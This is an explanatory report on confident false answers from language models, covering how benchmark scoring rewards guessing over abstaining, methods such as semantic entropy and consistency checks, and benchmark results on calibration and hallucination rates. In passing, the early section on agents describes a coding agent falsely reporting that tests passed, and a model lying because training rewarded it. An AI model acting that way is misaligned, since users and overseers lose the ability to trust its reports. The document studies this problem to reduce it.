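# Confident wrong answers from language models on hard tasks, and their effect on users' productivity

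## What confabulation is and how productivity is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any question. When a model cannot solve a problem, it often gives a specific, confident and false answer instead of admitting failure. Researchers call such an answer a confabulation. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three assistants on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters had several meanings and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One real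 expansion, which the paper includes in a diagram, is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the assistants said that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

A wrong acronym does little harm, but when a model makes the same kind of error in a proof, a legal brief or a program, somebody has to spend time finding it, or it stays in the finished work. It is easier to show that these errors occur than to measure how the harm they do compares with the time that the assistants save.

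### How developers build the models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To answer a question, the program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

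OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false. Large models seldom misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can still write a well-formed sentence that includes a date, and nothing in the sentence shows that the date is a guess. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model must err.

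Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rate its output, or have a program reward it, for instance when the model's code passes a set of tests. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it could not solve the problem. It can also teach a model to guess, because most tests of models score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A test with an error penalty gives one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention, and subtracts *L* points for a wrong answer.

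Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a browser. A coding agent like Claude Code reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. It can make false claims about its own work as well as about the world. For example, it can report that the tests passed when it never ran them.

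### Hallucination, error, lying and sycophancy

Hallucination is a more common and broader term than confabulation. OpenAI uses it for "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier survey in separating factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the document or instructions that the user supplied. An answer is a confabulation only if it is specific, confident and false, and the model lacked the knowledge or working solution to support it.

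Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened, and the model gives the wrong year, 1928. If the training text didn't include the date, this is a confabulation. If a local history in the training text gave 1928 by mistake and the model reproduced it, this is an ordinary error. It would be a lie only if the model had the right year available and gave another one anyway, perhaps because training had rewarded such answers. If the model said 1928 because the user had written "it was 1928, wasn't it?", this is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

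The user sees the same "1928" in every case, and checking it against an answer key doesn't show the cause either. Terven and colleagues add that a right answer can be marked wrong because the key lacks its wording. A count of wrong answers is therefore at best an upper limit on confabulation. To get closer to the cause, researchers have to ask the question repeatedly, look inside the model or change its training.

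Confidence has to be measured separately from accuracy. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. A model that is right one time in ten is also well calibrated if it gives each answer a confidence of 10%. If it instead states an invented date without qualification, it implies that it is nearly certain, and the user can't tell how much to doubt the date.

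### Arbitrary answers and semantic entropy

OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for this kind of variation within one model. The claim must be both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws. The two senses fit together if missing knowledge causes the disagreement between answers, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes, but missing knowledge does not always produce disagreement.

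Semantic entropy puts a number on the disagreement. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Take the share *p* of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, over the groups.

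(This is the simplified version, which counts answers. The full version weights them by the probabilities that the model assigned to their words.)

One of the paper's examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and the model sometimes gave G12D instead. Suppose that ten samples fall out as follows, with a third, invented answer added:

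| Meaning of the answer | Answers out of ten | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The entropy is 1.03, which indicates that any single answer to this question is unreliable, including the right one. If all ten answers had meant G12C but were each worded differently, they would form one group and the entropy would be zero. Without the grouping step, they would count as ten different answers and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum.

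Now suppose that all ten samples give the wrong answer, G12D. They again form one group, so the entropy is zero, just as it would be for a model that is right every time. This happens because semantic entropy measures only how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude misconceptions learned from the training data, lies told for a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. This limit matters for hard tasks, where a model may apply the same faulty method on every attempt. The method can also raise false alarms. For one question about the launch of a television service, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

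Across 30 combinations of question sets and models, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping and 50% for chance. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary answers make up a large part of the errors. That is a fair inference for their setting, but they tested small open models from 2023 on short questions and withheld the accompanying source passages, partly to induce confabulation. Their results therefore do not show that most errors of a current reasoning model are arbitrary in the same way.

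### What "persistent" and "hard" mean

Confabulation can persist across successive versions of a developer's model, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues say that rates have fallen substantially since the early models but that the problem remains in the best current ones. Even when the rate falls, confabulations can make up a larger share of a model's failures. Suppose one version fails 40 questions out of 100, abstaining on 10 and inventing answers to 30, while its successor fails 20, abstaining on 2 and inventing answers to 18. The number of false answers drops by 40%, but the share of failures that reach the user as confident falsehoods rises from 75% to 90%.

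Persistence within a conversation is a separate problem, in which a user objects to a wrong answer and the assistant defends it or invents another. Giving way at once is not necessarily better, since it is sycophancy if the first answer was right. A single-question test cannot detect either fault, so a fall in its error rate does not show how the assistant responds to objections.

A hard task is one that the model fails a large share of the time, regardless of how hard people find it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed human programmers on a range of tasks so that models could be compared on a common scale. On that scale, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A question set that was hard for one version may therefore be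 easy for the next, so a fair comparison of versions has to include tasks near the limit of each.

That limit also varies by subject. METR (2026), in a note on the weaknesses of its measure, puts the length of tasks that models can manage at 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A model's success on difficult code therefore gives users little reason to trust it on a visual computer task that looks trivial to them.

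### Time, output and self-report

Studies measure productivity in three ways. Some record how long a task takes. Others judge the quality or quantity of what people produced. Epoch AI, for instance, had language models estimate how long each accepted code change in one of OpenAI's projects would have taken without AI. It treats the result as only an upper bound on time saved, since longer contributions are not necessarily more valuable. The third method is self-report, in which workers estimate their own gain. It is the cheapest but also the least reliable. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

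Confabulation can make measured productivity look worse or better, depending on whether the user catches the wrong answer. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Getting an AI answer takes 5 minutes, and checking time, the time the user spends finding out whether the answer is right, is another 10. If the answer is right, the total is 15 minutes. If it is wrong and the user catches the error, the total is 75 minutes, because the user still has to do the task by hand. If the model had abstained, the total would have been 65 minutes, with no answer to check. If the user accepts a wrong answer without checking it, the total is only 5 minutes, which looks like the best result unless the study also examines the quality of the work.

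Even an accurate record of time can mislead about productivity, because it doesn't measure the value of the work. Speed gain is how much faster a person does a given task with AI than without it, while value gain is how much more valuable the person's total work is. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported a median speed gain of 3x and value gains of 1.4x to 2x. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer to build by hand but isn't that important to the project.

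The measured productivity gain can depend on whether the tasks counted are those done with AI or those done before it. METR (2026), in a study of its own staff's coding sessions, describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so the gain on that day's tasks is 20/8, or 2.5x. But if the researcher also split an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, AI would cut that earlier day's work from eight hours to five, a gain of only 1.6x.

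In a post on how people switch tasks, METR (2026) argues that value gain should fall between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. In one example from the post, AI cuts the time for some tasks by 80%, but total output rises by only around 17% because those tasks have a weight of about 0.11 in the total. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks on which the speed gain far exceeds the value gain. Their model assumes that people divide limited time among tasks to get the most value from it. An undetected false answer undermines that reasoning because it lowers the value of the work without changing the recorded time.

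None of these measures shows what the same person would have done without AI. Comparing users with non-users can introduce a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out of it. Keen programmers may adopt AI early, and they may already have been faster without it. Workers also use AI for tasks where they expect it to succeed. Random assignment addresses this bias. In METR's trials, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. With enough tasks, the two groups differ on average only in the use of AI, so the difference in time taken is an estimate of AI's effect.

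A study that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI covers only the tasks that participants submit. One developer told METR (2026) that they held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, because they feared having to do them by hand. Other participants had trouble recording their hours because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

Even a flawless trial of this kind measures only the net effect of AI assistance, which combines the help from right answers with the harm from wrong ones. To isolate the effect of confident errors, an experimenter has to vary the errors, for example by giving some users a confident wrong answer and others a right answer or an abstention on the same task.

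## Mathematical theory of why models guess

A language model trained on nothing but true statements would still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this for pretrained models, then argue that the way tests are scored discourages developers from removing the problem after pretraining. The argument about scoring also depends on how companies choose between models, so it can't be settled by mathematics alone. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. An earlier version, OpenAI's preprint of September 2025, has more on computationally hard problems and on whether hallucination is inevitable.

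### From judging statements to writing them

The proof links writing valid statements to a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make up a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution (the source that the training text samples), and half are errors picked at random. A pretrained model gives every text a probability, so it can serve as a judge. A probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "invalid". For any such model, Kalai and colleagues show that

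error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of verdicts on the test that are wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which a verdict can be wrong:

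- An error lies above the threshold. It makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- A valid text lies below the threshold. Twice the misclassification from such texts equals the probability that the training distribution puts below the threshold, and the model must put the same amount there, give or take δ. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of that amount, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

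Suppose a model's only task is to state one person's birthday. It never saw the date in training, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls below it. Every date is therefore labeled invalid, which is wrong only for the true date. Because the true date makes up half the test cases, the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

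The theorem assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors that a model may copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

### Why calibration matters

A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, which is consistent with the theorem because of the δ term. Abstentions count as valid text but are a small part of what people write. A model that only abstains therefore differs so much from the training distribution that δ is close to 1, and the bound falls below zero.

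A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probability the model gives to groups of texts, and doesn't require the model to state its confidence. It also doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*), where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x* from the training distribution. Suppose the model gives too much total probability to the texts above the threshold. Scaling their probabilities down by the same factor, and scaling all the others up to compensate, would then lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling has magnitude δ. So if δ isn't zero, any model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling can still lower its loss.

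Models are post-trained for other goals, which can undo this calibration. Charts reprinted in the OpenAI preprint show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues even say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain far more often than people do in the training text.

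### The singleton bound

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theory gives a number based on an estimator Alan Turing devised for the chance of encountering something new. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 50 are the only ones of their species in the log, the estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the log is 50/1,000, or 5%.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If the answers are random and unrelated to one another, then with a probability of at least 99%

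error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections matter for small collections. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, they take off about 2 percentage points and leave 18%. With one million they take off 12 points and leave only 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm gets its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound is close to the best possible.

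The number of singletons is used to estimate how many birthdays the model never saw and can only guess. The model may still answer a singleton correctly, for example by reproducing a birthday that it saw once in an obituary. The error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it occurs in the training distribution, where famous people come up far more than others. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than this average.

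Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same framework, points out that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. A fact is whatever belongs to the document distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true. The *Nature* version adds questions and abstentions and treats errors as a separate set, but the theorem still takes as given which statements belong in that set.

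According to Kalai and colleagues, empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. Invented references don't fit this relationship well, though. Publications should have a low singleton rate because they appear on authors' web pages, in their CVs and in other papers' references, yet language models are known to invent them. Errors must therefore have other causes as well, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only a minimum error rate.

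### Missing facts, poor models and hard computations

Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to poor models. A model is poor for a task if no model in its family can represent the task well, or if one can but training didn't find it. In this case, a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would, even when the training text contained them all.

Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, can be analyzed exactly. They predict each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so the probability it gives "her mind" must be the same in both sentences, as must the probability it gives "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

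Counting letters is a more recent example. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, answered correctly after spelling the word out letter by letter, which let it use information that both models had.

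The preprint treats computational hardness as a separate cause of error. If someone encrypts a message with a sound cipher and asks a model for the plaintext without giving the key, no known efficient method can find the answer, and more training text wouldn't help. "I don't know" is a valid response, and a model that offers a plaintext will almost certainly be wrong. The preprint also lists questions unlike those in the training text, and errors copied from that text, as causes.

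A hard proof rarely fits the missing-fact case, because its conclusion follows from definitions and axioms that the model has probably seen many times, whereas a birthday is arbitrary. If a mathematician could find the proof in a week, the problem isn't intractable like decrypting the encrypted message. The failure is then a case of a poor model, since a better model, or the same one with more steps, could have succeeded. An open problem may be intractable, but usually nobody can tell in advance.

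A model can fail at a hard programming task for any of these reasons. If the program has to call a company's private library, the model may invent function names because it is missing those facts. If the user wants a fast and exact solution to a problem that has no fast algorithm, the obstacle is computational. If the model has seen the language and the libraries but can't put the parts together correctly, it is a poor model for that task.

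For a poor model, the bound uses the lowest misclassification rate that any model in its family could reach. Kalai and colleagues can calculate that rate for trigrams, but they give none for modern models on proofs or programs. The theory therefore explains why errors on such tasks are to be expected, but it provides no figure for them comparable to the 20% for birthdays.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

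Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from using post-training to teach a model to abstain. Right-or-wrong marking gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and its expected score is higher if it has even a 1% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for an abstention. One of the nine, SWE-bench, has 2,294 programming problems from GitHub and scores a broken fix the same as an admission of failure. The exception is WildBench, which has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. An abstention could still score below a fair answer with some hallucinations, because the instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for the hallucinated one. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong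 answers, even in mathematics, so a bluff may earn credit.

With an error penalty, guessing pays only above a certain confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, compared with zero for abstaining. The answer is worth giving if *p* > *L*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table applies this to two answers, one 60% and one 80% likely to be right.

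| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3, the value that the *Nature* version uses.)

Exams have long used such penalties, and the preprint mentions Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that is equivalent to setting *L* = 1.

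### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to the paper, the ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those on which it isn't confident. OpenAI used the test to compare o4-mini with a later small reasoning model, GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini). The scores with penalties can be calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

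| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. Both models score below zero at *L* = 1, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score higher than either.

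Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and found lower accuracy for both models, 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. They then added an instruction saying that only correct answers would receive credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, which means GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

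This comparison shows that the less reliable model can score higher on accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy determines which models companies build. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't document a company rejecting a more reliable model because of its score.

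### The consistency check

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues looked at whether the usual scoring would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both answers and judges whether they agree.
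3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If they don't, it abstains.

For GPT-5, the check lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with *L* = 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. GPT-5 got 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 of the questions wrong without the check and 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 with it. The other models' error rates come from the same subtraction, and rounding may have shifted them by a percentage point or so.

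| Percent of questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also had lower accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check in all four cases.

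GPT-5 still got 14% of the questions wrong after its two answers had passed as consistent. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats, because the answers look consistent.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the marking rule in the question. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of *L* = 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The prompts in the experiment offered credit for abstaining in this way. When there was no such credit (*L* = 0), the prompts included an instruction to make a best guess, and the check selected the better of the model's two answers instead of abstaining.

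With the rule in the prompt, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and its score with *L* = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer would no longer have to give up accuracy to adopt the check.

Stating the rule without the check also raised Grok 4's score with *L* = 1, from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check alone did. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so its ordinary accuracy score had understated how many questions it could answer. These results suggest that part of the guessing is a default that an instruction can change.

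Even with the instruction, all four models scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9 without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on everything. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at *L* = 3, and fewer than 90% at *L* = 9, although the rule made an answer worthwhile only when its chance of being right was above those levels. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence, but the scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances or had reasonable estimates and didn't act on them.

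Existing benchmarks can adopt an open rubric without new questions. The rubric would measure what the preprint calls "behavioural calibration", which is whether a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Developers could also include the penalty in the reward during post-training.

### Penalties in ordinary use

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for errors. In ordinary use, a model has to infer from the context how serious an error would be. To illustrate the difference, they contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A model that follows a stated confidence threshold perfectly might still guess too readily when the prompt gives none.

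The right penalty also depends on whether the user checks the answer. In the earlier example of a task that takes an hour by hand, a user who always checks and always catches errors saves 50 minutes with a right answer and loses 10 with a wrong one, compared with an abstention. The error penalty is therefore 10/50, or 0.2, and this user is better off if the model answers whenever its chance of being right is above one in six.

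A user who doesn't check saves 60 minutes with a right answer. If a wrong one later takes ten hours to fix, the total is 605 minutes, 540 more than with an abstention. The penalty is then 540/60, or 9, and the threshold is 90%. The same model, giving the same answers, can abstain too often for the first user and guess far too often for the second. Right-or-wrong marking, with its penalty of zero, best fits people who can check an answer with almost no effort, such as a programmer with a complete set of tests.

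### Short questions and long problems

SimpleQA consists of short questions that each have one answer, so it is a natural test of the missing-fact case. In Google's revised version, dates, people, numbers and places account for about three quarters of the answers, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. SimpleQA's creators selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so the error rates above are much higher than users would see on everyday questions. According to the news site The Decoder, Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers predicts accuracy on long ones.

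Small chances of error accumulate over a long answer. If a proof has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. A model could therefore be justifiably confident of every line while the whole proof falls below the 75% chance of being right that a penalty of 3 requires for answering. To decide correctly whether to abstain, the model would have to estimate its confidence in the proof as a whole.

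The three-way division into right, wrong and abstained, which Kalai and colleagues chose for simplicity, is also too coarse for such work. In the preprint, they count a long response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but note that degrees of error would be more natural. A proof that is complete except for one clearly marked gap, a missing lemma, is more useful than a blank page, but a grader has to count it as wrong or as an abstention. The consistency check is also harder to apply, because valid proofs can look quite different from each other and invalid ones can share the same mistake.

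Web search and reasoning reduce errors but do not remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess. Some questions will also stay unanswerable for any model, such as the birthday of someone who never published it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, argue that language models will always hallucinate. Some form of this claim is certainly true for a system that must answer every question. Computer scientists have long known of well-defined questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

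The OpenAI preprint argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Its example is a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. The system can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. The theorem implies that the system must be badly calibrated, which is why the preprint says that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone.

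The two positions are compatible, since Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot answer every question correctly, and the reply is that it can decline to answer. But the database system avoids errors by declining so many questions that it is useless for most purposes. The preprint cites work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), who show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

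A useful assistant also has to decide which of its answers to withhold. This is another judgment of validity, and the assistant will sometimes get it wrong. In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check withheld 30 wrong answers per 100 questions from GPT-5's users, but it also withheld 7 right ones. By the scoring rule above, the check is worthwhile for any penalty greater than 7/30, or about 0.23. The user who checks everything, with a penalty of 0.2, would be slightly better off without the consistency check.

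## Test results on hard questions, proofs and code

If accuracy scores reward guessing, newer models might answer more questions without becoming more willing to admit failure. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found roughly this pattern in early models. They compared models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

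Larger models, and models post-trained to follow instructions, gave more right answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but gave wrong answers to many of those they no longer avoided. In several post-trained models, wrong answers made up more than 60% of responses that weren't correct. Zhou and colleagues also found no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on the models to make no errors.

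Part of the fall in avoidance is harmless. Early models often produced rambling text that ignored the question, and the study counted this as avoidance, so a model could become less avoidant just by learning to address the question. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, because leading models had nearly solved the older academic tests. Each model must state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. To calculate calibration error, the researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. They then combine the gaps as a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight.

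The exam's published results include these four models:

| Model | Right (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 89 |
| o1 | 8 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 50 |

Calibration improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. Suppose a model's output gives 92% confidence for every answer. If 3% of the answers are right, the calibration error is 89 points. If a later version gives the same confidence but 25% of its answers are right, the error falls to 67 points.

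GPT-5's calibration error was 50 points, so its stated confidence must also have become more informative or more modest. There is much less sign of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Its error was 72 points, close to the 70 points for a model that claimed 92% confidence on every answer and got 22% right.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% of them right and GPT-6 Astra 64%. The announcement gives no calibration errors for the new set. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that the models are well calibrated, since the imaginary model that always claims 92% confidence would still have a calibration error of 24 points if it got 68% right.

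HLE-Diamond is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. The leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. About two thirds of each model's misses were therefore on knowledge questions, where the missing-fact explanation is more likely to apply.

### What the hallucination rate measures

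The exam requires an answer to every question, so it can't show whether a model would abstain if allowed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis that allows abstention. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

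As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch, the test's index uses an error penalty of *L* = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. The test also has a separate hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This ratio is calculated only over the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are false. The 60% that Zhou and colleagues found is the same kind of ratio.

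TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, which is the share of false answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. In results that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 54% of the questions right and missed 46%, and 91% of those misses comes to 42% of all questions.

GPT-5.5 is a similar case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The April 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* confirm the accuracy and give an index of 20. The index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 got 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions wrong. That is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly, which confirms the hallucination rate.

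The same arithmetic works for other models. All the shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the other published figures, as are the hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and the shares of right answers for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Rounding may have shifted the calculated shares by about one percentage point and Fable's hallucination rates by about four. The last two rows use version 1.1 of the test, which has somewhat different questions.

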